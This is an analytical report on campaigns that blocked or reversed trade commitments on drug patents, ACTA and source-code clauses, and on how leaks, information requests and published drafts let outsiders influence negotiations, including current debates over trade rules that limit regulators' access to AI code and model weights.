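Trade commitments are hard to undo, but opponents have sometimes blocked or reversed them. In 2001 developing countries persuaded the World Trade Organization (WTO) to declare that TRIPS should not stop them from protecting public health. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected an anti-counterfeiting treaty that the EU had already signed. House Democrats had a drug-industry rule removed from the USMCA in 2019, and in 2023 the United States stopped asking for source-code and data rules at the WTO. Most of these victories were partial, and some did not last.

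### Patents and AIDS at Doha

't Hoen (2003) wrote in *TRIPS, Pharmaceutical Patents and Access to Essential Medicines* that AIDS was killing close to 8,000 people a day in developing countries. Drugs could keep patients alive, but patents kept prices far above what most patients could afford. TRIPS allowed governments to issue compulsory licenses for cheaper copies, but governments that tried to lower prices faced lawsuits and trade threats. 't Hoen worked on the medicines campaign at the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, so this is an insider's account, though it quotes the rival treaty texts at length.

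South Africa passed a law in 1997 that let it import patented drugs from countries where they cost less. Its drug manufacturers' association and 40 companies, mostly multinationals, sued in February 1998. The United States withheld trade benefits from South Africa, and the European Commission also put pressure on the country. Activists then disrupted Al Gore's presidential campaign rallies, accusing him of killing babies in Africa, and the United States changed its policy at the end of 1999. The companies' legal case also weakened when it emerged that the most disputed part of the law followed a draft by experts at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The companies dropped the suit in April 2001. *"Rights" and wrongs* (Forman, 2008) argues that the case and the public anger about it transformed the world's approach to AIDS treatment in sub-Saharan Africa.

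Brazil had meanwhile shown that cheaper drugs could work. It made some AIDS medicines itself and threatened compulsory licenses to bargain down the price of others. AIDS deaths there fell by more than half between 1996 and 1999. The United States filed a WTO complaint about Brazil's patent law in February 2001 and withdrew it that June, after campaigners protested.

African governments then took the issue to the WTO. In September 2001 they and 19 other countries proposed a declaration that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health." The United States, Japan, Switzerland, Australia and Canada circulated a rival text in which they stressed the value of patents for research and tried to limit any flexibility to emergencies.

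The developing countries had leverage because the WTO decides by consensus. Rich countries wanted ministers to launch a new round of trade talks in Doha, Qatar, that November, two years after an attempt in Seattle failed. The WTO's head, Mike Moore, said on the opening day that the medicines dispute could block the new round. The United States had offered the poorest countries more time to introduce drug patents and had offered sub-Saharan Africa a moratorium on legal disputes. Critics saw this as an attempt to split the coalition. Its members took the extra time, rejected the moratorium and stayed together. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a legal analysis, credits that unity with preventing the EU and the United States from outmaneuvering them.

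They were also lucky with the timing. Weeks before the meeting, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and politicians. The United States and Canada said they were willing to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro if supplies ran short, which made it hard for them to tell African governments that patents had to come first.

Brazil and the United States negotiated most of the final wording. The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), adopted on November 14, states that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent Members from taking measures to protect public health." The words "does not" describe what the treaty already means, whereas the African draft's "shall" might have created a new exception to it. The declaration also confirms that each country may choose its grounds for compulsory licenses and decide what counts as a national emergency.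 Rich countries failed to add a sentence saying that the declaration left everyone's rights and obligations unchanged.

*Reframing the issue* (Odell, 2009) describes the winners as a coalition "lacking obvious power". The drug industry had argued that patents were not the problem and that weaker patents would devastate research. Its international federation officially welcomed the declaration, but American companies asked the US Trade Representative to reopen the talks after governments had agreed on the text.

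### How the drug rules returned

According to the GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2007), US officials regarded the Doha declaration as a political statement that created no new rights and did not rank health above patents. In 2002 Congress told negotiators to respect the declaration, but also to seek patent protection similar to that in US law. The GAO examined the 11 free trade agreements that followed.

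All 11 contained three rules that can delay cheaper copies of a drug, none of which appears in the Doha Declaration. Data exclusivity prevents a regulator, usually for at least five years, from relying on the original maker's trial results to approve a copy. Patent extensions lengthen patents to make up for delays by patent offices and drug regulators. Patent linkage bars the regulator from approving a copy while a patent is in force.

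US negotiators did give way on compulsory licensing, which the declaration named. Only two of the agreements, with Singapore and Australia, restricted it, and USTR considered both countries developed. But data exclusivity could make a compulsory license useless, because a company with permission to make a drug still needs the regulator's approval to sell it. USTR had concluded nine of the 11 agreements by the time officials put a public health representative on any of the industry advisory committees.

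Research suggests that data exclusivity can have large effects. *All Costs, No Benefits*, a study of Jordan, found that it delayed generic competition for 79% of the medicines that multinational companies launched there between 2002 and mid-2006. Jordan had signed its agreement with the United States before Doha, so the study is evidence of the rule's effects, not of how the rule returned. Infojustice reports that, across several countries, drug prices grew 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points faster each year once data exclusivity was in place. At three extra points a year, prices after a decade would be about a third higher than they would have been otherwise.

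Opponents got some of these rules loosened after Democrats took control of Congress and President George W. Bush needed their votes for new trade agreements. *US To Loosen Drug Patent Provisions In Some Trade Deals* (Vaughan, 2007) reports that under a compromise announced on May 10, 2007, Peru, Panama and Colombia would no longer have to extend patents or provide linkage, though their courts had to offer patent owners a fast way to challenge a copy. Their five years of data exclusivity could also start when the United States approved a drug, rather than when they approved it later themselves.

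Suppose the United States approved a drug in January 2010, and its maker applied in Panama in January 2012 and got approval that June. Under the old wording, exclusivity in Panama would last until June 2017. Under the compromise as Vaughan describes it, exclusivity would end in January 2015 if Panama relied on the American trial data. The campaigner James Love expected the compromise to shorten exclusivity by six months at most, because he read the outline as covering only drugs approved abroad within six months of their American approval.

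PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, warned that weaker protection abroad could threaten future medicines. Health campaigners were disappointed that the five years remained at all. South Korea, as a richer country, got only one of the changes, a reference to the Doha Declaration in the body of its agreement.

### A treaty the EU had already signed

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) set stricter standards for enforcing copyright, trademarks and other intellectual property rights. Yu (2011), in *ACTA and Its Complex Politics*, calls it a "country club" agreement because rich and like-minded governments negotiated it over eleven rounds and left out most of the developing world. Eight countries signed in October 2011, and the EU and 22 of its member states followed in January 2012.

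ACTA still needed the European Parliament's consent. Parliament could approve or reject the agreement but not amend it, as Scoop's *European Parliament Rejects ACTA* (2012) explains. It had gained a veto over nearly all EU trade agreements only in 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect, and had never used it.

Digital-rights groups told Europeans that ACTA would criminalize people who shared files online and obstruct the trade in generic medicines. Dür and Mateo (2014) found it puzzling that a few citizen groups with little money beat a well-supported business campaign. They conclude that the groups first drew public attention to the treaty, this attention brought in more groups, and decision-makers responded to both. Crespy and Parks (2017), in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*, put more weight on cooperation between campaigners and sympathetic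 members of Parliament. These alliances existed before the street protests, which then helped those members win over colleagues. Parliament also wanted to show that its new power was real.

Five parliamentary committees opposed ACTA, according to Jasserand's *European Parliament* (2012). The trade committee voted 19 to 12 against it, the legal blog IPKat (2012) reported. On July 4, 2012, the full Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The European Parliament (2012) said it had received a petition with 2.8 million signatures. ACTA's supporters had asked to delay the vote until the EU's highest court ruled on whether the treaty was compatible with EU law. When that request failed, many of them abstained.

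Business groups had lobbied for ACTA to the end. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2012), lists a letter from the employers' federation BusinessEurope urging members of Parliament not to rush to reject the agreement, and a joint statement by 22 industry groups asking them to pass it.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that a draft EU–Canada trade agreement (CETA) repeated several of ACTA's articles, in places word for word (see the table in Geist 2012). In EDRi's *Is CETA introducing ACTA through the back door?*, Geist warned that the same rules would be harder to reject inside a much larger trade agreement. The draft dated from February 2012, five months before Parliament's vote, so officials had not included the articles to get around that vote, but they did have to decide whether to keep them. By November, Geist (2012) was relaying reports that the EU had dropped its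 demand for the criminal provisions. ACTA itself never took effect, because it needed six ratifications and only Japan ratified it.

### Biologic drugs and a new House majority

Biologic drugs, which are made from living cells, include many expensive treatments for cancer and arthritis. The USMCA that President Trump signed in November 2018 required at least ten years of exclusivity for these drugs. American law already gave twelve, so the clause would not have changed American prices at first. But Congress could not have cut the period below ten years without breaching the treaty. Critics of source-code clauses now make the same complaint, that a trade agreement fixes a policy legislators may want to change.

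Democrats had won control of the House earlier that month, and Congress had to pass a law before the agreement could take effect in the United States. House Democrats used the next year to demand changes. Unions cared most about enforcing labor standards in Mexico, while consumer groups focused on drug prices. On December 10, 2019, the three governments signed a protocol that deleted the article on biologics. The House then approved the agreement 385 to 41, and the Senate approved it 89 to 10 in January.

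PhRMA objected that the deletion removed protection for companies that develop new drugs and would do nothing to make medicines more affordable for Americans. Public Citizen's *Redo of USMCA Better Than Original NAFTA After Yearlong Effort* (2019) credited congressional Democrats, unions and consumer groups. It concluded that trade agreements with new monopoly protections for drug companies were no longer politically viable.

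The biologics article has not returned to the USMCA, but the agreement kept other rules the industry wanted. Public Citizen's *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) point out that the agreement still requires patent extensions for delays at the patent office, and that drug companies have attacked the way Canada applies them.

Technology companies lost almost nothing in the same renegotiation. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi tried late in the process to remove an article that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but failed. The source-code clause also survived, and Public Citizen's 2019 statement did not mention it. Democrats could have held up the agreement over that clause as they did over biologics, but few voters had heard of it.

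### The American reversal of October 2023

In the fourth case, which involved no vote, USTR told other WTO members in October 2023 that it no longer supported its own proposals on source code, cross-border data flows and data localization. It explained that many countries, including the United States, were reviewing their policies on data and source code, and that trade rules should not prejudge the outcome. American officials later said that these rules could amount to "massive malpractice" and even "policy suicide", according to *Digital Trade Agreements* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2025), a paper for the European digital-rights network EDRi.

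Senator Elizabeth Warren, other Democrats, unions and consumer groups had been pressing for such a change. The size of their contribution is unclear, because USTR's explanation matches their arguments but also fits the views of Biden appointees who wanted to regulate large technology companies anyway. In the other three cases, campaigners clearly helped bring about a vote or a negotiated text.

Business associations protested to the White House. The most damaging criticism came from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for trade. He called the decision a win for China. Critics feared that China would shape the WTO's digital rules if the United States stopped leading, and that it would escape commitments on data and source code.

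Later events gave little support to either fear. The text that negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no binding source-code rule, so China avoided an obligation it would probably have refused anyway. The text does not endorse Chinese demands for code, and Britain, Singapore and the EU kept signing source-code clauses of their own. The critics have a stronger case that the United States gave up a bargaining position, since American officials would have found it awkward to object to another country's demand for code while reconsidering the rule themselves.

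The reversal lasted two years, until the second Trump administration began putting source-code clauses into its reciprocal trade agreements in October 2025. USTR did not need anyone's permission to drop the rules or to bring them back.

### Protest and the power to block

| Rule or treaty | Opponents | What they could block | When they acted | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading of TRIPS on medicines | Developing countries, AIDS activists, medical charities | A new round of WTO talks | Six years after TRIPS took effect | Data exclusivity, patent extensions and linkage in US trade agreements |
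| ACTA | Digital-rights groups, protesters, members of the European Parliament | EU ratification | After signature | Similar articles in a draft EU–Canada agreement, some of them reportedly dropped |
| Ten years' exclusivity for biologics in the USMCA | House Democrats, unions, consumer groups | The US law that put the agreement into effect | After signature | Nothing on biologics in the USMCA |
| Source-code and data rules at the WTO | Democratic legislators, unions, consumer groups, USTR officials | The United States' own proposals | During negotiations | Source-code clauses in ten US agreements |

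In each case, some of the opponents could withhold something the other side needed. The protests against ACTA mattered because Parliament had a veto, and the unions' demands in 2019 mattered because the House had to vote. Both campaigns succeeded after the agreements had been signed. The victories that changed a treaty's text or blocked the treaty have lasted better than the one that rested on a policy decision, although the drug industry soon got much of what it had wanted before Doha through rules the Doha declaration did not cover.

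The failure of Europe's large protests against austerity after the financial crisis fits this pattern. Crespy and Parks note that governments handled the crisis mostly among themselves and left Parliament on the margins. The protesters therefore had no veto to call on.

EDRi did not stop the source-code clause in the EU's digital trade agreement with Singapore. In April 2025 Domínguez de Olazábal urged Parliament to demand amendments before ratifying the agreement, largely because of that clause and the rules on data. The European consumer organization BEUC and the trade union confederation ETUC shared these concerns. Parliament had the same veto it had used against ACTA, but this time there was no mass protest, and the agreement took effect in February 2026 with the clause still in it. The clause may also have been easier to defend because it allows advance access to code, which gave supporters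 a good answer to the most serious objection.

This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and the four in the table were included because the campaigners won. The table would look the same whether campaigners had won four of five attempts or four of fifty, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of success. Nor can it be used to separate the effect of a good campaign from that of an anthrax scare or a midterm election. The cases are also not independent, since campaigners learned from one another and groups such as Public Citizen took part in more than one campaign. Crespy and Parks say that they used ACTA to build a theory rather than to test one. The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims. They show, for instance, that an agreement can still be blocked after a government signs it, and that a campaign can win without large protests.

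### Today's opponents of AI secrecy

The current campaign has only a few members in the places where earlier campaigns won. In November 2025, 17 House members, all Democrats, asked USTR to delete the USMCA's source-code clause (Members of Congress, 2025). Warren and Schakowsky made the same request in a July 2026 letter. The House members' filing also cites a letter about the USMCA review from 686 labor and civil society groups, but it does so to support changes to the agreement's drug-patent rules, which doesn't show that all 686 groups oppose software secrecy.

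The House members argue that the source-code clause is redundant because the WTO's TRIPS agreement already protects trade secrets. This is their weakest point, because TRIPS, unlike the clause, leaves regulators free to demand those secrets. If the clause were redundant, deleting it would not help regulators.

Their proposal on discrimination is more useful. It would replace the USMCA's non-discrimination clause for digital products with wording adapted from the US–Korea trade agreement. A law would breach the new clause only if it treated products worse because they were foreign, or if its main purpose was to protect domestic ones. A footnote would add that a rule applied equally to everyone is lawful even if it affects foreign products more. An AI safety law with a revenue threshold would be much easier to defend under that text.

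Opponents have less power to block the agreements than House Democrats had in 2019. The administration has signed its reciprocal trade agreements without the special negotiating authority under which Congress votes on each one. A revised USMCA would need a vote if it required changes to American law. An annex that only restrained governments from demanding model weights might not require such changes, since no federal law requires companies to hand over weights.

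The European Parliament is a more promising place to stop a clause. It can still refuse consent to the EU's agreement with India, which the two sides had concluded but not signed in January 2026. But that agreement's source-code clause has an unusually broad exception that mentions trustworthy AI, so campaigners would have to persuade Parliament to reject a major trade agreement over one of its least restrictive secrecy rules. ACTA, by contrast, dealt almost entirely with enforcement, so members could vote it down without giving up lower tariffs.

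Governments are also more divided than they were at Doha, where African countries negotiated as a bloc and refused an offer that would have split them. The countries that accepted American source-code clauses in 2025 and 2026 negotiated separately, each hoping for lower tariffs, and Malaysia obtained a public-interest footnote that Cambodia did not. India has opposed adding the digital trade agreement to the WTO's rulebook, but mainly because it objects to optional agreements there, and it has accepted source-code clauses with Britain and the EU. In Britain, a House of Lords committee has recommended a review of such clauses, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes, but that is a much weaker step than a government refusing to sign one.

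The coalition might grow fastest if it added people with a practical grievance. The House members point out that six American states have begun to adopt right-to-repair laws, which can require manufacturers to share the software needed to fix a tractor or a motorized wheelchair. Farmers who can't repair their own equipment already know how software secrecy harms them, and many live in districts that elect Republicans. The medicines campaign also had help from a group with a practical stake, generic drugmakers, who stood to gain from looser patent rules. No AI company is known to be lobbying against source-code clauses, although smaller developers might benefit if regulators could examine their largest rivals.

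### Whether AI has an equivalent of the AIDS deaths

Medicines campaigners could explain in a sentence how a trade rule killed people. Patents kept prices high, and patients who could not pay died. Campaigners could also point to the Indian company Cipla, which in February 2001 offered a year's supply of AIDS drugs for $350 per patient, when the patented versions cost $10,000 or more in rich countries. Brazil's falling death rate showed that treatment worked.

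People have already blamed AI systems for deaths. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Such cases get wide attention, but source-code clauses have little to do with them. The parents relied on their son's saved conversations, and the USMCA would not stop an American court from ordering OpenAI to produce its code. To match the medicines campaign, opponents would need a case in which a trade commitment stopped a regulator from carrying out an inspection that could have prevented a death, and no such case is publicly known.

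Public Citizen tries to fill the gap with comparisons. It likens the USMCA's clause to letting drug companies sell medicines without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. That goes too far, because the clause has an exception for inspections and does not prevent a government from testing a product before sale. Volkswagen's emissions software is a better example, since the company hid the cheating in code and the extra pollution harmed people's health. But those victims are known only through statistical estimates, and no trade agreement kept regulators from the code.

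Visible deaths may matter less than the AIDS case suggests. The campaign against ACTA won largely because people feared for their freedom online, and the 2023 reversal involved no public outcry. During the COVID-19 pandemic, deaths did not guarantee success. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend TRIPS rules on patents, trade secrets and other rights for COVID vaccines, tests and treatments. More than 100 countries supported the idea, and in May 2021 the United States backed a waiver for vaccines. The decision ministers adopted in June 2022 only made it easier for developing countries to override vaccine patents. It still protected trade secrets, which manufacturers needed along with patent rights to copy the most advanced vaccines. Governments never agreed to extend the decision to tests and treatments.

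Opponents of AI secrecy also lack an example like Brazil's AIDS program, which proved that the policy access-to-medicines campaigners wanted would save lives. The closest equivalent would be a case in which a regulator examined a model's code or weights and found a serious danger that outside testing had missed. The European Commission is the regulator most likely to do this, but its detailed inspection rules date only from July 2026.

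## What leaks, information requests and published texts have achieved

By the time the European Parliament voted on ACTA, it could only accept or reject the treaty. Opponents who want to change a single clause usually have to learn about it while negotiators are still drafting. Governments rarely volunteer drafts at that stage, so outsiders have relied on leaks, information requests, public comments, reports to legislators and, in the EU, official publication of proposals.

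### Drafts that leaked

ACTA's negotiators took nearly two years to release a draft, according to TorrentFreak's *ISP Liability For Infringement Nuked, ACTA Leak Reveals*. The first American proposal for the internet chapter had raised the prospect of "three strikes" rules, under which internet providers cut off customers whom copyright owners repeatedly accuse of piracy. A draft of the chapter that leaked in February 2010 allowed three-strikes systems but did not require them, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *ACTA Internet Document Leaked, New EU Transparency Call* (2010).

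A complete draft leaked the following month, with notes on each government's position. Japan's negotiators had written that some proposals conflicted with Japanese law on internet providers, so either the treaty or the law would have to change (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010). Techdirt's *ACTA Released, Only Very Slightly Less Awful Than Expected* (2010) reported that the European Parliament voted 633 to 13 to demand the text, and that the governments published it on April 21. The governments had removed the countries' positions, so Geist (2010) advised readers to compare the official text with the leaked one.

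A later draft leaked in September, despite American opposition to another official release. It no longer required internet providers to monitor their customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Leaked ACTA Text Removes Burden On ISPs; Much of Text Still Bracketed* (2010). Geist (2010) wrote that the governments were by then close to agreeing on the internet chapter, so the earlier leaks had come at a much better time for anyone who wanted to change it.

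The leaks probably added to existing pressure against the monitoring rule. The rule disappeared within months of campaigners objecting to it in public, but internet providers had long resisted policing their customers, and Japan's comments show that at least one government had legal objections before the public saw the draft.

The effect of the Trans-Pacific Partnership leaks is just as hard to isolate. WikiLeaks published drafts of the agreement's intellectual property chapter in November 2013 and October 2014, and health campaigners used them to attack American proposals on drug patents. The United States wanted twelve years of exclusivity for biologic drugs, but the final text, agreed in October 2015, required eight, or five combined with other measures. But Australia and several other governments had also opposed the longer period in the talks.

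The leaked Trans-Pacific chapters apparently did not include the one on electronic commerce, so most outsiders could not read its source-code clause until November 2015, a month after the talks had ended. A similar clause had leaked in June 2015 from separate talks on trade in services. Those talks stalled in 2016, but not because of the leak.

### The European Commission publishes its own proposals

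The EU opened talks on a trade agreement with the United States (TTIP) a year after Parliament rejected ACTA. In July 2014 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, began an inquiry into the secrecy of the talks. The Commission promised in November to publish more, and it released its first set of legal proposals in January 2015, as O'Reilly closed the inquiry. The promise came before her conclusions and during growing protests against TTIP, so the inquiry was one of several pressures on the Commission.

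The Commission published its own proposals but kept the American ones and the combined drafts secret. O'Reilly had urged the Commission to tell the United States how important it was for Europeans to see the combined drafts before the deal was final. Outsiders got many of these drafts only when Greenpeace leaked 248 pages in May 2016.

Publication may have helped change the EU's position on investment disputes. Under many older treaties, foreign investors can sue governments before private arbitrators. In September 2015 the Commission published a draft that would replace the arbitrators with a standing court, then discussed it with national governments and Parliament before sending it to the United States in November. But a public consultation had drawn almost 150,000 replies in 2014, most of them hostile to the old system, so the Commission would probably have looked for an alternative anyway.

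Under the policy, the Commission also published its 2019 proposal for the World Trade Organization's digital talks, which included a source-code clause. This allowed Kristina Irion to examine how the clause would affect AI oversight in a study published in January 2021, more than three years before negotiators settled on a text. Negotiators eventually dropped the clause, but mainly because the United States had stopped supporting it.

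### Requests that came back late or empty

Freedom-of-information laws have rarely produced a draft in time to change it. In 2009 USTR refused a campaign group's request for ACTA texts on national security grounds. In 2013 an appeals court let USTR withhold a paper interpreting one phrase in a proposed agreement for the Americas, although those talks had collapsed years earlier. The government had argued that other countries might hold it to that interpretation in future negotiations.

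Information requests have been more useful for studying lobbying. The journalist William New sued USTR and in 2015 obtained hundreds of pages of emails between officials and industry advisers about the Trans-Pacific talks. The emails showed close contact, but officials had blacked out much of the substance, and the talks ended four months after he received them. In Europe, requests revealed the trade department's edits to the draft AI Act, but only after the Commission had made them.

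Other requests go unanswered. Thirteen months after the tariffs of April 2025, Public Citizen's *Statement for the Record* (2026) said that nobody had replied to a request for the administration's full report on its "America First Trade Policy", a report that would help explain the tariffs.

### A spoken report on the USMCA

The law that approved the USMCA required USTR to invite comments, hold a hearing and report to two congressional committees before the July 2026 review. The report was due at least 180 days before the review, by January 2. It had to include the precise recommendations the United States would make, the US position on extending the agreement and the views of the trade advisory committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026).

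The public comments worked reasonably well. USTR received 1,514 of them, heard nearly 150 witnesses in early December 2025 and published the transcript within a week. The comments let the public learn of CCIA's proposal on model weights eight months before the review, and Public Citizen published its criticism in December, early enough to influence a draft. The comments showed what companies wanted, but outsiders still could not tell whether American officials meant to adopt the idea.

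They could have learned this from the report to Congress, but that December Agri-Pulse, which covers farm policy, found that USTR planned to deliver it orally in a closed session. A former official from the first Trump administration said the law did not require a written report. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, objected, as did the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican, which said Congress had intended the report to be written.

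On December 16 Elizabeth Warren and two other Democratic senators, Ben Ray Luján and Tina Smith, asked US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer to publish his negotiating objectives by the January deadline. In their letter, published on Warren's Senate website (2025), they complained that a ninety-minute briefing was too short to deal properly with so many comments. They also asked which outside groups had helped set the objectives or seen them.

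The senators pointed out that the first Trump administration had published its objectives for the original USMCA talks in 2017. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the negotiating authority then in force expressly required USTR to publish its objectives 30 days before talks began, whereas the law on the joint review requires USTR only to "report". The agreement's rules on cars are a better comparison, since USTR published written reports to Congress on them in 2022 and 2024, according to its page *Biennial Reports to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*.

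Greer briefed the committees on December 16 and 17 and published his prepared remarks, *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees* (Greer, 2025). In them, he said he would recommend renewal only if Mexico and Canada resolved a list of issues. The demands on Canada included changes to its dairy, streaming and online news policies. Source code and model weights were not on the list, though Greer called it non-exhaustive. He mentioned CCIA's AI annex only as a suggestion from a witness.

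Greer also said most of the trade advisory committees supported extending the agreement. Their reports were confidential, but he offered summaries to committee members and cleared staff. The public therefore could not learn whether the digital committee had asked for an AI annex. In his remarks, Greer did not answer the senators' question about who had shaped the objectives.

A former Democratic congressional aide told Agri-Pulse that "all the incentives are against transparency". In 2017 USTR had reason to keep members of Congress informed because it needed them to approve the final agreement, but this time it may not need a vote. The aide added that transparency had already declined under President Biden.

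USTR must report to Congress again at least 70 days before each annual review. If the committees ask, it must also give them any text it plans to propose at the meeting. If the next review took place on July 1, 2027, the report would be due by April 22, but the three governments have not set a date. An interim deal reached outside a review meeting might not trigger the 70-day rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could amend the law to require written reports.

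A binding interpretation of the existing source-code clause could be even harder to detect in advance. Under Biden, Crapo, Wyden and Grassley complained that USTR had drafted interpretations of the USMCA's investment rules without notifying Congress. Officials could presumably draft an interpretation on model weights without telling Congress either.

### When the reciprocal agreements became public

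The United States published none of its negotiating drafts for the reciprocal trade agreements, according to Public Citizen. The US Trade Representative released the texts of the agreements with Malaysia, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Indonesia when it announced that the governments had signed them. The negotiating authority that expired in 2021 would have required it to publish an agreement at least 60 days before signing.

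In written answers to Wyden, Greer promised that members of Congress could comment on proposed texts before USTR shared them with another government and would see each agreement before it was signed. He would not commit to a new public consultation, citing the fast pace of the talks and the comments USTR had already collected on foreign trade practices. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *A Few Questions and Answers (and Then More Questions)* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

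Malaysia's trade minister briefed members of parliament on the talks in August 2025, according to the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry's *Maintaining and Strengthening Malaysia's Trade and Investment Competitiveness* (2025). But two days after the October signing, one member was still demanding the full details, The Star reported in *Concerns raised over Malaysia's new trade deal with US in Dewan Rakyat* (2025).

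Indonesia had signed a nondisclosure agreement. In February 2026 its chief negotiator said he could not reveal the contents of its trade deal with the United States until the two presidents had signed it, according to *Indonesia-US tariff talks concluded, deal awaits signing, says minister* (Ghifari, 2026). The article also recounts reports that Indonesia had refused a clause requiring it to consult Washington before making digital trade deals with other countries. That clause was already public in the Malaysian and Cambodian agreements. Publishing one country's text can therefore help people in the next country know what to look for, although Indonesia's negotiators had presumably seen the demand in their own draft.

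Bangladesh signed a nondisclosure agreement too, but a 21-page American draft leaked there in July 2025, seven months before the two countries signed the final text. *Bangla Outlook* published the draft, and the columnist Emon wrote that government departments reportedly pressed its editor to withdraw the story. The commerce adviser, Sheikh Bashiruddin, said in August that Bangladesh had removed provisions that could harm its interests, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Questions mount on necessity of US-Bangladesh NDA* (2025). He did not identify the provisions or credit the leak, so it is unclear whether publishing the draft changed anything.

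The final agreement, signed three days before a national election, contains the phrase "Bangladesh shall" 131 times and the equivalent for the United States six times, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh must comply with 131 conditions, US with only 6*. A member of parliament called for the agreement to be cancelled. The text was published at signing, too late to change the wording, but the agreement had not taken effect, so opponents could still try to stop it.

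### The case for confidential talks

Negotiators have good reasons to keep some things secret. A government that reveals the least it would accept is likely to get no more than that. Trade deals also exchange concessions in one industry for gains in another, and farmers who learn of a concession on beef may organize against it before the government has won anything in return. Greer told the committees that a closed session would allow "a candid conversation". Bangladesh's commerce adviser said confidentiality prevents interference by third parties, which is a real concern for a country negotiating with Washington while it trades heavily with China.

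These arguments apply less to opening proposals, which the other side's negotiators already have. Publishing them informs only the public and other governments, and need not reveal how far the country would compromise. The EU has published its proposals since 2015 and has still concluded agreements with Japan and New Zealand. The EU published a full draft agreement with Britain in March 2020, Britain published its own in May, and they reached a deal on December 24, though the year-end deadline may have mattered more than the openness of the talks.

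Details of the World Trade Organization's 2022 decision on COVID vaccine patents became public before Congress had seen the text. After the Senate Finance Committee complained, the organization's director-general released a draft, and ministers adopted a decision the following month. TTIP failed after the Commission opened up its side of the talks, but the public was already hostile, and Donald Trump's election ended the remaining momentum.

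Secrecy can also make an agreement harder to approve. Before the European Parliament rejected ACTA, Peter Yu argued in The WIPO Journal that the negotiators' insistence on a backdoor deal had damaged the treaty's legitimacy. None of these cases shows what would have happened under the opposite policy. They are evidence against the claim that publishing proposals generally prevents agreement, but they provide little evidence about publishing a government's fallback positions, which the EU also keeps secret.

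### Which measures came early enough

The measures below are in order of how well they informed outsiders about a text while negotiators could still change it.

| Measure | When outsiders learned something | What they learned | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official publication of proposals | Before or during talks | One side's wording | A new EU investment proposal, though opposition began earlier |
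| Leaked drafts | During talks | The combined text, often with each country's position | ACTA's monitoring rule disappeared, though providers also opposed it |
| Public comments | Before the USMCA review | What companies and their opponents wanted | None known |
| Reports to Congress | Six months before the USMCA review | A partial list of American demands, without treaty wording | None known |
| Publication at signature | After talks ended | The full agreement | None to the signed wording |
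| Information requests | Usually after the decision | Internal papers, often with passages removed | None known |

The dates support the broad ranking well. Information requests and publication at signature came too late in nearly every case, while officially published proposals and leaks came early enough. Which of those two should rank first is less certain. Leaks reveal more, and the change to ACTA is at least as good an example as the EU's investment proposal. Official publication ranks first because it can happen in every negotiation, while nobody can count on a leak.

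There is much less evidence that any of these measures caused a text to change. ACTA and the Trans-Pacific Partnership are famous partly because their drafts leaked and people fought over them, while researchers give less attention to leaks that had no effect.

Early disclosure also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In July 2017, USTR published objectives that included a rule against forced disclosure of source code. Opponents had 16 months before the USMCA was signed, and another year while House Democrats renegotiated it, but the source-code clause stayed in the agreement.
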